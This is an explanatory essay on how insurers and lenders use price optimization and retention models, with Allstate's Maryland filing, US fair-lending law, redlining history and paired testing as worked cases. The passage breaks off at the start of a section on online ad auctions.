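# What insurance and credit regulation shows about profit-maximizing systems that overcharge or drop vulnerable customers

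## How insurers and lenders choose customers and set prices

Insurers and consumer lenders learn what a customer costs them only after the sale. A car insurer cannot know in advance which drivers will crash, and a lender cannot know which borrowers will stop paying. Both therefore study the records of past customers to estimate what a new one will probably cost, and use that estimate to decide whom to serve and what to charge.

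Many firms now also predict behavior, such as whether a person will accept a quote or stay after a price rise. A firm that combines the two predictions can search for the customers and prices that bring in the most money. An *optimizer* is any system, automated or partly human, that picks prices, offers or customers to maximize a business measure such as profit. Examples include a pricing committee with a spreadsheet and a machine-learning model that issues quotes without human supervision. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have tried many ways to restrain optimizers, partly because they can harm *vulnerable customers*, who are poorly placed to avoid harm because of, for example, low income, age, illness, discrimination or a lack of alternatives.

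### Four decisions

Two invented customers will serve as examples. Ruth, who is 70, has insured her car with the same company for twelve years. Daniel wants to borrow $10,000 for one year to buy a used car.

Marketing determines who hears of an offer. Ruth's insurer may mail discounts to some neighborhoods and skip others, and a lender with no branch or advertising near Daniel may never receive his application. Underwriting, as both insurers and lenders call it, is the firm's decision whether to accept an applicant. The price an accepted customer pays is a premium for Ruth and interest and fees for Daniel. Renewal or withdrawal comes later. Ruth's insurer sets a new premium every year and may decline to renew her policy, and Daniel's lender may refuse him a second loan.

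A rule often restricts only one of these decisions. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015) covers only rates. The paper sets aside risk selection and marketing, where insurers could use the same techniques. An insurer whose prices a regulator controls can still choose where to advertise.

### Cost, margin and the chance of leaving

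A customer's *expected cost* is the average amount the firm would spend per customer on many similar customers. Suppose Ruth's insurer expects $600 in claims and $150 in expenses, so her expected cost is $750. Her *indicated premium* is her expected cost plus a normal profit. If a normal profit is $50, her indicated premium is $800.

Daniel's lender makes a similar calculation. It pays $400 to obtain the money and $100 to service the loan. Daniel has a 3 percent chance of defaulting, which would cost the lender $5,000, so the expected loss is $150. These costs total $650. At an interest rate of 7 percent, Daniel pays $700 in interest, which leaves the lender $50.

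The *margin* is the price minus the expected cost. At the prices above it is $50 for each customer, but a firm can choose a different margin. The NAIC uses "rate" for an estimate of future costs and "price" for a figure that also reflects management decisions about matters such as marketing and competition. In a 2019 interim report, *General insurance pricing practices*, the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that most of the home and motor insurers it sampled set prices by adding together the expected claims, their own costs and a margin that they set for individual consumers.

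How far a firm can raise the margin depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly the chance of buying or renewing falls when the price rises. Suppose Ruth would renew with 95 percent probability at $800 and 93 percent at $900. The price rises by 12.5 percent and her chance of staying falls by about 2 percent, an elasticity of roughly 0.17. Leo has the same expected cost but compares quotes every year. He would also renew with 95 percent probability at $800, but only 30 percent at $900, an elasticity of about 5.5. A firm's *retention* is the share of its customers who stay. Analysts use records of past customers and their decisions to build a *retention model*, which predicts whether a given customer will stay after a given price change.

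The expected profit from a renewal offer is the margin multiplied by the chance that the customer accepts:

| Customer | Chance of renewing at $800 | Expected profit at $800 | Chance of renewing at $900 | Expected profit at $900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 95% | $47.50 | 93% | $139.50 |
| Leo | 95% | $47.50 | 30% | $45.00 |

If these are the only two prices available, an insurer that maximizes profit charges Ruth $900 and Leo $800. *Customer lifetime value* extends this calculation over the years a customer is likely to stay. If Ruth's premium stays at $900 and her chance of renewing stays at 93 percent each year, the insurer's expected profit from her next five renewals is about $606, ignoring interest. For Leo, at $800 and 95 percent, it is about $215.

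*Price optimization* means adjusting cost-based prices according to predicted customer demand in order to reach a business goal. According to the NAIC, insurers have long considered how close they could come to the premium they needed without driving policyholders away. They relied largely on judgment and adjusted prices for broad groups, such as a whole rating territory. Statistical models let them adjust prices for much smaller groups and, potentially, for individuals. Earnix, a company that sells pricing software, surveyed 73 major insurers in 2013 and found that 45 percent of the large ones already used some form of price optimization. State regulators, however, reported few filings that mentioned it.

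### Two ways to lose

Ruth's extra $100 is the simpler harm. She pays more than Leo for the same risk because she is unlikely to leave. The FCA, the British regulator, found in its *General insurance pricing practices market study* that home and motor insurers identified the customers most likely to renew and raised their prices each year. Many of those customers believed the renewal offer was competitive. Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk.

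It is less clear whether the people who stay are also the people least able to afford it. Consumer advocates told the NAIC that price optimization would fall hardest on low-income and minority customers, who they said shop around less. The surveys that the regulators collected gave mixed results. In a poll by the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, 68 percent of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61 percent of those above $100,000. The Insurance Research Council asked about shopping in the previous twelve months and found that 21 percent of households with incomes under $20,000 had shopped, against 26 percent of those with $100,000 or more. Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped (33 percent) and Hispanic respondents the least (22 percent).

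Both income patterns can be true because the survey questions differ. Neither survey measured how people respond to a particular price rise. Ruth might be a wealthy woman who dislikes paperwork, or a widow who cannot use a comparison website. An optimizer will charge both women the same price if they have the same predicted chance of staying.

The other harm occurs when a firm cannot charge a customer enough. Suppose Ruth has two accidents, her expected cost rises to $1,200, and a regulation stops the insurer from charging her more than $1,000. The insurer now expects to lose $200 each year she stays. Her loyalty used to make her valuable, but now it increases the expected loss. At the same 93 percent chance of renewing, the insurer expects to lose about $809 over her next five renewals. She has become a *low-value customer*, one whose expected revenue, at the price the firm may charge, barely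 covers or falls short of expected cost. Because the insurer is better off without her, it can decline to renew her policy or, where the law forbids that, give her reasons to leave and stop advertising to people like her.

Without the limit, the insurer would keep Ruth at $1,250, a price she might be unable to pay. Credit works the same way. If Daniel's chance of default were 30 percent, his loan would cost the lender $2,000 but bring in only $1,800 under an interest cap of 18 percent, so the lender would turn him down.

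Low-value customers and vulnerable customers only partly overlap, which affects the choice of remedy. A rich man with a string of speeding tickets may be a low-value customer without being vulnerable. Ruth may have been vulnerable before her accidents, when she was one of the insurer's better customers.

### Two legal standards

American insurance law compares price with cost. Almost all states require that personal insurance rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Under Section 10-4-403 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, a rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-run profit, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the service. It is inadequate if it is clearly too low to cover projected losses and expenses, or if its continued use would tend to create a monopoly. It is unfairly discriminatory if, after allowing for practical limitations,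 price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses." Discrimination in this sense need not involve race or sex. Charging Ruth $900 and Leo $800 is a plain case of it. The ban on excessive rates would not always help Ruth, because in some states, including Vermont, a rate in a competitive market is not considered excessive.

The cost standard leaves some room for judgment, because an indicated premium is an estimate and regulators accept some departures from it. For instance, an insurer that overhauls its rates may phase in a large increase over several renewals. The NAIC nonetheless recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage, apart from such temporary differences. A risk profile is the set of characteristics that the insurer's own rating plan uses to calculate the premium, so how much this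 limits insurers depends on which characteristics regulators allow in the plan.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968, as amended, forbids discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes and in other housing-related activities. It covers discrimination by race, color, national origin, religion, sex, disability or familial status, which chiefly means having children at home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited credit discrimination by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. Both civil rights laws forbid *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait. It is disputed whether they also forbid *disparate impact*, which means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on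 its face.

The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims in housing cases in 2015. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, or HUD (2026), proposed in January to delete its regulations on these claims and leave the matter to the courts. The deletion would not overturn the Court's decision, and it was still a proposal when HUD (2026) issued a supplemental notice in August.

The change has gone further in credit. Federal regulations had recognized an "effects test" since 1977, based on congressional reports from 1975 and 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) abandoned that reading of the law in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. The bureau argues that the statute lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in other laws. But a 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies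 were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the statute allows an effects test.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, which affects marketing. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the earlier ban had stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they placed branches or advertised. Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents two organizations that sued over the rule in Massachusetts on October 29. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance and others had already sued in Washington on May 27, arguing that the bureau exceeded its authority.

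Lawyers writing in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) expect the rule to have its largest effects on car loans, credit cards and personal loans, a group that includes Daniel's loan. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws that recognize such claims remain in force. Ruth's car insurance is neither housing nor credit, so neither the Fair Housing Act nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers it.

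Home insurance can fall under both standards, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ. An insurer charges $1,300 in the east of a city, where the expected cost per home is $1,250, and $900 in the west, where it is $850. The $400 difference in price matches the difference in cost, so the rates satisfy the insurance standard. But 70 percent of the insurer's Black customers live in the east, compared with 20 percent of its white customers, so Black customers pay $1,180 on average and white customers pay $980. That gap alone does not make the rates unlawful. But if the extra claims come from old roofs, and the insurer could predict claims equally well and narrow the racial gap in prices by inspecting roofs, a court could find the pricing by district unjustified.

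Conversely, a surcharge can fail the cost standard without producing any disparity between groups. This would happen if the same insurer added $100 to the bill of every customer who was unlikely to leave, and such customers were equally common in every protected group.

### Specification and oversight remedies

A *specification remedy* is a rule that changes what the optimizer may use, pursue, charge or earn. A regulator might forbid Ruth's insurer from using her predicted loyalty, cap Daniel's interest rate, or arrange payments so that a customer with an expected cost of $1,200 is worth keeping. An *oversight remedy* is a rule that lets someone outside the pricing team see, test or correct what the optimizer does.

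The options that the NAIC gave state regulators in 2015 include both specifications and oversight measures. One specification would have kept each adjusted price between the current rate and the indicated rate, and another would have barred insurers from using measures of retention to define a risk class. Under the oversight measures, an insurer might have to disclose any difference between the prices it proposes for new and existing customers with the same risk profile. It might also have to file a chart of expected loss ratios, the share of premiums that it expects to pay out in claims, under its current and proposed prices. A wider spread under the proposed prices could mean that some customers were subsidizing others more than before. Regulators needed these disclosures because they lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' models independently.

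The text of a rule is poor evidence of its effect. A ban on charging for loyalty could bring Ruth's premium down to $800, or it could bring Leo's up to $900. A cap could save Daniel money or leave him without the loan, and an insurer could comply with a disclosure rule without changing any prices. Judging either kind of remedy requires evidence of what customers paid, whom firms refused and who left, compared with a time or place where the rule did not apply.

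## Finding out what a pricing system maximizes

Pricing software makes a number, its *objective*, as large or as small as possible within limits called *constraints*. The NAIC suggested that regulators ask insurers about both, including the minimum and maximum value of each constrained variable. Even if an insurer truthfully answers "profit" or "retention", the regulator must still work out what prices will follow.

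### The most profitable price

Let p be the price, c the expected cost and r(p) the chance that the customer renews at that price. The insurer's expected profit is r(p)(p − c).

If the insurer raises the price by one dollar, it earns an extra dollar whenever the customer stays, so it gains r(p) on average. But the customer is now slightly less likely to stay. If the chance of renewing falls by s(p) for each extra dollar, the insurer loses s(p) times the margin. At the most profitable price, the gain equals the loss:

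r(p) = s(p)(p − c), so p − c = r(p) / s(p)

To calculate a price, the insurer needs a formula for r(p). A common choice is the logistic curve, r(p) = 1 / (1 + e^(bp − a)), where a reflects the customer's attachment to the insurer apart from price and b measures the customer's sensitivity to price. If b is 0.02, each extra dollar reduces the odds of renewing by about 2 percent. Allstate (2019), one of the largest American car insurers, told Georgia's insurance department that it fits its retention models with a "logit link", which produces this kind of curve.

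On the logistic curve, s(p) equals br(1 − r), so the best margin is:

p − c = 1 / (b(1 − r))

The chance r depends on the price, so software has to search for the price that satisfies the equation. Only one price does, because a higher price increases the left side and reduces the right.

Two more invented customers, Nina and Omar, each have an expected cost of $800 and an 80 percent chance of renewing at the insurer's best price. Nina's slope is 0.02 per dollar and Omar's is 0.01. Nina's margin is then 1 / (0.02 × 0.2), or $250, and Omar's is 1 / (0.01 × 0.2), or $500. The insurer charges Nina $1,050 and Omar $1,300 for the same risk.

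| Price | Nina's chance of renewing | Expected profit from Nina | Omar's chance of renewing | Expected profit from Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $850 | 99.5% | $50 | 99.7% | $50 |
| $1,050 | 80% | $200 | 98% | $245 |
| $1,300 | 2.6% | $13 | 80% | $400 |

If a normal profit were $50, the indicated premium would be $850, and at that price the two customers are almost indistinguishable. The insurer can tell them apart only by observing how similar people responded to price changes, and it may change prices to find out. The Consumer Federation of America's *Price Optimization and Earnix Presentation* (2014) describes a webinar whose presenter suggested a test on 1 percent of customers. The insurer would raise prices by 0.5 percent for one tenth of that group, 1 percent for the next tenth, 1.5 percent for the next, and so on.

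The formula also implies that a small change in cost changes the best price by only 1 − r times as much. If Omar became $10 cheaper to insure, his best price would fall by about $2, whereas an insurer that added a fixed margin to cost would lower his price by the full $10. An overseer who can see both costs and prices can look for this weak response to cost.

Counting future profit lowers Omar's price only a little. If keeping him this year is worth another $100 in future profit, the insurer should price as though he cost $700. The price that maximizes its profit then falls from $1,300 to about $1,281.

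### Fitting optimized prices into a rating plan

American insurers usually calculate premiums from a *rating plan*, a set of base rates and multipliers that they file with the state. The NAIC white paper uses a classification by the consulting firm Towers Watson to describe three ways to combine such a plan with predictions of demand.

*Ratebook optimization* adjusts the multipliers already in the plan. The Consumer Federation of America took an example from a presentation by Earnix, a pricing software company. For a driver under 21 with a five-year-old Ford, optimization raised the combined value of three multipliers from 2.05 to 2.15, an increase of 4.6 percent. Small increases compound, so when the federation added five more multipliers with hypothetical increases, the driver's premium rose by 24.9 percent.

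This method applies the same multiplier to everyone in a class, so it cannot produce different premiums for customers with the same risk profile, as the Casualty Actuarial Society told the NAIC. But a whole class can still pay more than its costs justify if its members rarely leave.

*Individual optimization* prices each policy separately, based on its cost and predicted demand. The NAIC believed this method was more common in American retailing and in foreign insurance markets. *Hybrid optimization* keeps the cost-based plan and adds one more multiplier from a demand model. That multiplier may or may not be related to expected cost.

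Any of these methods can be constrained or unconstrained. An unconstrained optimizer would charge Nina and Omar the prices in the example above. A common constraint keeps the new price between the customer's current premium and the indicated premium. Suppose both customers now pay $900 and their indicated premium is $850. The most profitable prices for the insurer are well above $900, so a profit-maximizing system keeps both premiums at $900. The constraint protects Omar from a $400 increase, but neither customer gets the $50 reduction.

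### The Earnix survey

The 2013 Earnix survey is the usual source on how common price optimization is. Its respondents were 73 executives and pricing professionals at car insurers in the United States and Canada. Among large insurers, those with more than $1 billion in gross written premiums, 45 percent optimized prices, another 29 percent planned to soon, and 3 percent had no plans to. Among smaller insurers, 12 percent optimized prices and 41 percent planned to.

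The NAIC attributed the 29 percent to all companies, but it applies only to the large ones. Earnix reported that 74 percent of large insurers optimized or planned to, the sum of 45 and 29, in the press release *Insurance Companies are Increasingly Using Advanced Analytics to Better Understand Customers*. There were so few respondents that each large insurer's answer moved these percentages by more than a point. Earnix also had a reason to make the practice look widespread, because it had warned in an advertisement that late adopters would be at a competitive disadvantage.

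Earnix, which sells pricing software, described the purpose of price optimization differently to different audiences. Its survey report gave "maximizing profitability" at a chosen rate of policy growth as an example of what price optimization does. In March 2014, an Earnix manager told state regulators that it was a misconception that American insurers used it to maximize profit. The Consumer Federation of America called this political spin. But insurers set their own objectives in such software, so regulators needed a particular insurer's settings to determine what it was maximizing, whatever the vendor said.

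### Allstate's Maryland filing

Allstate filed a new rating plan in Maryland in 2013 and later supplied premiums for nearly 93,000 policies. After regulators questioned the plan, the company described its settings in unusual detail.

In its reply to Maryland, Allstate explained the calculation column by column. It first sorted policies into *micro-segments*, each defined by the customer's territory, the gender and exact birthdate of the oldest driver, and the years with a previous insurer. For each micro-segment, it listed the *current premium* and an *indicated premium* from a new model of expected claims. It then chose a *selected premium* through repeated calculations that took account of "policyholder disruption and business considerations."

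Allstate then worked backward from the selected premium to a personal multiplier. It subtracted fixed expenses and other charges the multiplier didn't apply to, then divided the remainder by what the ordinary rating plan would charge without those items. For example, if the selected premium is $900, those items total $100, and the ordinary plan would charge $750 without them, the multiplier is $800 / $750, or about 1.067. Allstate assigned the closest multiplier from a preset list, a step it called Complementary Group Rating. This fits the NAIC's description of hybrid optimization.

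The Consumer Federation of America's *Smoking Gun Reveals Allstate's Illegal Auto Insurance Pricing Scheme* (2014) found that under Allstate's micro-segments, a man in one Wisconsin town born on January 12, 1968 would pay 29.5 percent more than an otherwise identical man born on April 9. Allstate (2016) told Colorado's regulator that birthdate merely helped identify the policy, because its computer system could not attach a multiplier to a policy number. So Allstate had probably not concluded that people born in January were more loyal. But the federation had read the table correctly, and a new customer who matched an existing micro-segment would receive its multiplier.

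The selected premium is where the optimization took place. In Colorado, Allstate gave its objective as the largest possible number of vehicles expected to remain insured through the coming policy period. It had three constraints:

- Each premium had to stay between the current and indicated premiums.
- No premium could change by more than 20 percent.
- Total premiums had to stay the same unless the company filed for an overall change.

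Allstate used one model to predict who would renew and another to predict who would leave partway through a policy. The Maryland attachments, which begin with Allstate's *Loss Model Variable List*, show that the renewal model used the current premium, the expected change in premium, the three previous changes and the number of past renewals.

With total premiums fixed, a system that maximizes retention can single out the same people as one that maximizes profit, even though its goal sounds kinder. Suppose Ruth and Leo each have a 95 percent chance of renewing, and the insurer needs another $100 from one of them. Paying it would lower Ruth's chance to 93 percent or Leo's to 30 percent. The insurer would keep an expected 1.88 customers if it charged Ruth and 1.25 if it charged Leo, so the system that maximizes retention raises Ruth's price.

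When Louisiana's regulator asked about two similar customers who were both due an increase, Allstate (2015) replied that "the less elastic customer may be selected to increase by more," meaning the customer less sensitive to price. It added that both premiums would stay between the current and indicated premiums.

### Who would have paid more

The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, analyzed the Maryland data with Consumer Reports, a consumer organization. They obtained records for 92,792 policies and dropped 70 whose ZIP codes they could not match to census data. The rest fell into three groups:

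| Outcome under the plan | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction of at most 0.5%, or no change | 48,700 | 52.5% |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.5% |
| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 2.0% |

The first group was the customers paying more than their indicated premiums. Their median overpayment was $150.04 for six months, and their median reduction would have been $1.92. One man was paying $6,149.75 against an indicated premium of $1,795.52, and Allstate planned to cut his bill by $5.83. In a companion article, The Markup put the withheld reductions at more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

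Among customers due a substantial increase, the size of the current premium mattered most. Those who paid more than $1,883.97 for six months, and whose indicated premium was at least $381 higher, generally faced increases of up to 20 percent. Customers below that threshold faced about 5 percent at most, though 200 customers who met both conditions would also have received the smaller increase.

The Markup tested the pattern with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree sorted 99.69 percent of the policies held back for testing into the correct group. That figure overstates the tree's performance, because the plan's constraints largely determined whether a premium went up or down. But the tree also identified 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data and wrongly predicted a large increase for only seven other policies.

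Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County show the effect:

| | Man with the expensive policy | Man with the cheap policy |
|---|---|---|
| Current premium | $2,617.42 | $814.48 |
| Indicated increase | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| Planned increase | 20.0% ($522.45) | 4.8% ($39.17) |
| Selected premium | $3,139.87 | $853.65 |

The men presented different risks, with indicated premiums of about $3,185 for the first and about $992 for the second. By Allstate's own estimate, both would still have paid less than their indicated premiums, the first by about 1 percent and the second by about 14 percent. The plan treated the first man worse than the second, but the customers it overcharged were those due reductions.

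Consumer Reports (2020) inferred that Allstate expected drivers with cheap policies to shop around and those with expensive policies to stay. But Allstate's system could have favored raising expensive policies even if both groups were equally sensitive to price. Suppose that a 10 percent increase makes any customer 5 percentage points less likely to stay. The increase adds $260 to a $2,600 policy but only $80 to an $800 one, so a system designed to keep as many vehicles as possible while collecting a fixed total would raise the price of the expensive policy. This would not explain why nobody in Maryland faced an increase between about 5 and 9.5 percent, so some feature of the retention models or the constraints must also have mattered.

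The plan never took effect in Maryland. The state's regulator disapproved it in May 2014 as unfairly discriminatory, though Allstate maintains that it withdrew the filing. The company called The Markup's reporting "inaccurate and misleading" because it concerned an unused plan, but raised no specific objection to the statistics. The data show what Allstate proposed to charge, but not how many customers would have left or what the company charged in other states, where it says it used different versions of the model.

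### Allstate's defense

Allstate mainly argued that customers need protection from sudden premium changes. A new claims model can sharply change thousands of premiums, and the next model may reverse some of those changes. Allstate also pointed out that the traditional method, in which staff adjust one multiplier at a time, can move a premium the wrong way. In its example, a truck owner due an 8.4 percent increase received a reduction instead. The personal multiplier avoids that mistake.

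But an insurer can smooth price changes without predicting who will leave, for example by closing the same fraction of the gap between each customer's current and indicated premiums at every renewal. Under the Maryland plan, the man with the expensive policy would have moved 92 percent of the way to his indicated premium and the man with the cheap policy 22 percent. Customers due reductions would have moved about 1 percent of the way on average. The transition also had no end date. Allstate told Colorado that there was "no mechanism in this process to prioritize or force movement" to the indicated premium. When some states objected, the company removed the retention models and used the same multipliers to move premiums uniformly.

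Allstate argued that any premium between two sound estimates is itself sound. This argument is weakest when the estimates are far apart. For the man who paid $6,149.75, they differed by more than $4,300, and the argument would justify any premium between them, even though Allstate considered the new model more accurate.

The company also described its changes as revenue neutral, meaning that increases and reductions cancel out. In Louisiana the average planned change was zero. Revenue neutrality limits what the insurer collects in total, but one customer can still pay for another's discount. The Maryland figures do not balance. The 1,831 customers with large increases would have paid at least $179 more each, or about $328,000 together, while the reductions averaged $2.46 across 48,700 customers, or about $120,000.

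Higher retention can save money that an insurer might pass on to customers. In Allstate's illustration for Louisiana, raising the share of policies that renew from 90 to 92 percent reduced expenses from 6.0 to 5.8 percent of premiums. On Maryland's median premium of $860.49, that would save about $1.72, while customers due reductions were overpaying by an average of $218.47.

In Georgia, Allstate argued that it used only variables the law permitted. But a regulator who allows age as a predictor of accidents has not necessarily allowed it as a predictor of loyalty. And the Maryland renewal model included a customer's past premium increases, which Allstate did not list among the inputs to its claims model.

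Finally, Allstate said it checked that it would charge identical premiums for identical risks. But it had yet to find two policies in any state that matched completely, so it had no matching policies to compare. Allstate calculated that its existing Colorado rating plan allowed more than 6 × 10³² combinations of characteristics. A rule that requires equal prices for equal risks cannot restrain an insurer if no two of its customers have the same recorded characteristics. Regulators would need to compare prices with expected costs instead.

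### Do poorer customers shop around less?

In the two surveys from the previous section, the Insurance Information Institute found more price comparison among people with low incomes, while the Insurance Research Council found slightly less. In the council's survey, the share of households that had shopped rose by no more than two percentage points from one income bracket to the next. The difference was larger in a 2006 Brookings Institution report cited by the Consumer Federation of America, in which nearly one in three low-income households said they did almost no shopping around, compared with about one in eight higher-income households. But the federation described that research as covering goods and services in general.

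The surveys are more consistent on how few people shop regularly. In a 2012 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, 24 percent of policyholders had never shopped for car insurance and another 34 percent had rarely done so. So an insurer can find many people like Omar at every income level.

Shopping is also only a rough guide to what these systems predict. Towers Watson told the NAIC that its demand models estimate how likely a customer is to renew or accept a quote, not how much the customer shops. Someone may compare prices every year and stay because no other insurer offers a lower price. A poor driver with a bad credit record could easily be in that position.

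The Maryland data cannot settle the question, because they include neither income nor the number of drivers on a policy. A prosperous family with three cars might pay a premium above $1,883.97, but so might one driver in an expensive ZIP code. The Markup found that large increases fell disproportionately on men, on policies whose oldest driver was between 41 and 62, and on ZIP codes where at least 75 percent of residents were nonwhite. Older customers were more likely to miss out on reductions. Of those aged 63 or over, 70.8 percent were due a reduction. The median reduction they were due was $163.79, but the median they would have received was $1.64.

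## Finding out who is refused, avoided or targeted

Allstate's Maryland data covered only existing policyholders, so they would not show drivers the company had refused or its agents had never contacted. To find such people, an investigator has to start with everyone who could have been a customer and work out why some never became one. The investigator also has to check the terms of sale, because a firm can accept customers and sell them a bad product.

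### Redlining

*Redlining* means refusing or restricting business in whole neighborhoods, often those where racial minorities live. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency that refinanced mortgages, graded city neighborhoods by lending risk, treated race as a financial risk, and colored the lowest grade red on its maps. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, told its appraisers that a change in the race of a neighborhood's residents generally lowered property values.

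Insurers kept similar maps. In January 1968, the President's National Advisory Panel on Insurance in Riot-Affected Areas published *Meeting the Insurance Crisis of Our Cities*, which quoted an underwriting guide that recommended drawing "a red line around the questionable areas" on office maps. A New York agent testified that companies there called such places K.O. areas, short for "knock-out".

The panel surveyed about 1,500 homeowners and 1,500 business owners in poor areas of six cities. Close to 30 percent of the homeowners and more than 40 percent of the business owners had serious problems with property insurance. Yet only 6 percent of the homeowners had no fire insurance, and just over half of those said they could not get it. A count of uninsured homes would have missed most of the problem. Some residents had policies they could barely afford or expected to lose, and many did not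 file legitimate claims because they feared cancellation.

The panel concluded that these areas had insurance problems mainly because companies had regarded them as unprofitable since before the riots. It found severe problems even in St. Louis, which had no riots. Insurers said that another wave of riots could bankrupt them, but the 1967 riots had cost them less than $75 million, compared with $715 million for Hurricane Betsy in 1965. Old wiring, crowded buildings and narrow streets could make fires more likely or more destructive, but a particular house might have none of these problems. Companies found it easier to exclude an area than to assess each property.

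A simple calculation shows why that could be profitable. Suppose an inspection costs $30, a sound house brings in a margin of $50, and half the houses in an area are sound. The insurer has to inspect two houses on average, at a cost of $60, to find a sound one. It would lose $10 on each policy, so it ignores the area, although it would profit from every sound house if it already knew which houses were sound.

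Much of this exclusion left no record. An agent who submitted too many risky applications could lose the right to sell a company's policies, so many agents avoided the inner city. One in Kansas City admitted to discouraging customers there. When agents kept people from applying, the company would have few refusals on file.

Insurers could also make an area as risky as they feared by avoiding it. Banks would not lend on uninsured property, and owners who could not borrow could not make repairs. An insurer that sold no policies in an area also collected no claims records that might have corrected its view. The panel's proposals led to insurance pools of last resort, but companies could still turn away many of the same houses under rules that mentioned neither race nor location.

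### Rules against old and cheap houses

Some insurers refused to insure houses above a certain age or below a certain value. Insurance Journal (2001) reported that Farmers, a large insurer, had settled a lawsuit that grew out of complaints by two Black women in the Toledo area. They said the company would not sell them replacement coverage because their homes were built before 1950.

American Family, which sold home insurance in Milwaukee, also had a rule based on a house's *replacement cost*, which is what a builder would charge to rebuild it. The company sold replacement coverage only if the house's market value was at least 80 percent of that cost. A house that would cost $100,000 to rebuild but would sell for $60,000 did not qualify, even if its roof was sound. Such houses are common where property prices are low.

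The Justice Department began investigating American Family in 1988. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the Fair Housing Act applies when insurers refuse home insurance because of race, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *U.S. v. American Family Mutual Insurance Company*. In 1995, the company agreed to pay more than $16 million, including legal fees.

In *Justice Department Obtains $16 Million Settlement Against American Family Mutual Insurance* (1995), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the company's employees had told agents to consider race, and had overlooked defects in white neighborhoods but denied coverage for the same defects in Black ones. The department also alleged that Black homeowners disproportionately received inferior, more expensive "repair cost" policies, while white homeowners with similar risks received replacement coverage. It said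 the company insured a much smaller share of homes in Black neighborhoods than in comparable white ones, a gap the department could not explain by nonracial factors or actuarial data. American Family neither admitted nor denied the claims, and the court made no findings of fact.

An insurer can have legitimate reasons for rules like these. An owner who would receive $100,000 for a $60,000 house might profit from a fire. A small policy costs about as much to administer as a large one but brings in less money, and an old house may have old wiring. The Justice Department's *Consent Decree* with the company replaced the rules with narrower measures that still addressed these concerns:

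| Possible concern | Rule the company dropped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner could profit from a fire | Market value of at least 80% of replacement cost for replacement coverage | A threshold of 40% for standard replacement coverage; below that, coverage of up to 1.5 times market value |
| Small policies do not cover their fixed costs | Minimum home value and minimum amount of insurance | A minimum premium of $88 for masonry homes or $95 for frame homes |
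| Old houses may be in poor repair | Maximum age | Objective standards for the roof, heating, wiring and plumbing |

The $60,000 house could now qualify for standard replacement coverage. A $30,000 house with the same replacement cost could get $45,000 of coverage.

Other insurers made similar changes. Nationwide agreed in 1997 to pay $13.2 million and to stop using a home's age or market value in underwriting. *Risk-Based Homeowners Insurance Under Siege* (Detlefsen, 2010) describes these as objective criteria that insurers gave up under government pressure. The Lawyers' Committee (2015), a civil rights organization, argued in a legal brief that actuarial risk could not justify using them.

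Claims records could help settle the disagreement by showing whether old houses have higher losses than new ones whose roofs, wiring and plumbing are in the same condition. If they don't, age is only a rough substitute for condition, and an inspection would predict claims better. If they do, the insurer has a reason to charge more for old houses, though not necessarily to refuse them.

### Sending testers

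The Justice Department also found that American Family's agents had failed to return Black customers' calls and refused to keep appointments. People treated this way may never apply, so records of rejected applications may not include them. *Paired testing* can detect the problem. Two people of different races pose as customers with similar homes, and an investigator compares how the company treats them.

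Housing Opportunities Made Equal, a fair housing group in Richmond, Virginia, used this method against Nationwide. HOME of Virginia (2023), as the group is now known, says it paired houses that were alike in all respects, one in a good, mostly Black neighborhood and the other in a good, mostly white one. In seven of 15 tests, Nationwide gave a quote to the white tester but not to the Black tester, according to Insurance Journal (2000).

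The strength of this evidence depends on how many tests favored the Black tester. If the company treated both races alike, a test in which only one person got a quote would be equally likely to favor either tester. The chance that seven such tests would all favor the white tester is 1 in 128. But if three other tests had favored the Black tester, chance alone would produce a result at least as favorable to the white testers about 17 percent of the time. Investigators therefore need to report how many tests favored each tester and how many were ties.

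A jury awarded the group $100.5 million in 1998, of which $500,000 was compensation. HUD (1998), which had funded the testing, praised the verdict. Virginia's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in January 2000 by four votes to three, ruling that the group itself had suffered no injury. The decision was about who could sue, so it did not discredit the tests. The parties then settled, for $17.5 million according to the group.

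The Milwaukee consent decree required American Family to pay an independent civil rights organization to run at least 50 paired tests a year. Each agent in the county had to log the name and address of everyone who asked about home insurance, and the settlement compensated people whom the company had deterred from applying. The tests and logs cover people who contact an agent, so they cannot identify a homeowner who never learned that the insurance was available.

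### Advertisements that miss people

An online advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad. It holds an auction each time it has a space to fill. The winner depends on the bid, the predicted chance that the user will respond, and the ad's quality.

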